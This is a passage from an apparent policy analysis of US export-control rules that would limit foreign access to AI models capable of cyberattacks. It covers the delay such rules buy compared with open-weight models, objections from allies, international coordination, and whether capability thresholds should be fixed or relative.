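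The benefit of blocking foreign access would depend on how far open models were behind closed ones. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed model's ability to find software flaws six months after the closed model's release. Blocking foreign access on launch day would then delay foreign attackers by six months at most. If officials took two months to test the closed model and two more to write a rule, all while the model was on sale, the maximum delay would shrink to two months. A six-month delay might be well worth having if defenders used the time to repair important software. But many defenders are foreign too, and a blanket ban would delay them just as long.

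BIS could limit this problem by exempting closed models no better than the best open-weight one, as it did in 4E091. The government might also try to restrict hosting of open-weight models by controlling the chips that run them, since a foreign user who sends requests to a server with H100s is arguably accessing both the model and the chips remotely. That would not cover copies run on chips the user already owns.

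### Allies

Allied governments have particular reason to object to a rule based on the phrase "foreign person", because the phrase puts a British hospital in the same category as a Russian intelligence unit. The June order shut out even the UK's AI Security Institute, whose evaluations were also useful to the United States.

A license exception for allied countries, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, would remove much of this problem. But any list of favored countries offends those left off it, and some of them, such as Singapore, are important markets for American AI companies.

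Cooperation would also help because customers can change suppliers if the United States restricts access and a country with comparable models or chips doesn't. The MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment, would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls, according to Faisal. A similar period could work for rented chips, because data centers take years to build. It would be far too long for a newly discovered cyber ability, so a government would probably have to act alone then and negotiate afterwards.

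### Standards that go out of date

Any fixed threshold will eventually be wrong, because it will cover more and more ordinary products as models improve. A benchmark also stops helping officials decide which models to restrict once every new model passes it. The UK institute's hardest simulated network may already be close to that point.

Officials could define the threshold relative to other models, for example as anything clearly better at cyberattacks than the best open-weight model. The threshold would then rise as open-weight models improved, without a new rule. But developers would find it harder to plan, because a foreign laboratory's release could suddenly change their obligations, and the government would have to keep testing both open-weight models and the models it might control. A relative threshold could also leave a very dangerous model uncontrolled because a similar one was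 already public. That may be the right result for an access rule, which can't do much once people can download an equivalent, but other laws would have to deal with the remaining danger.
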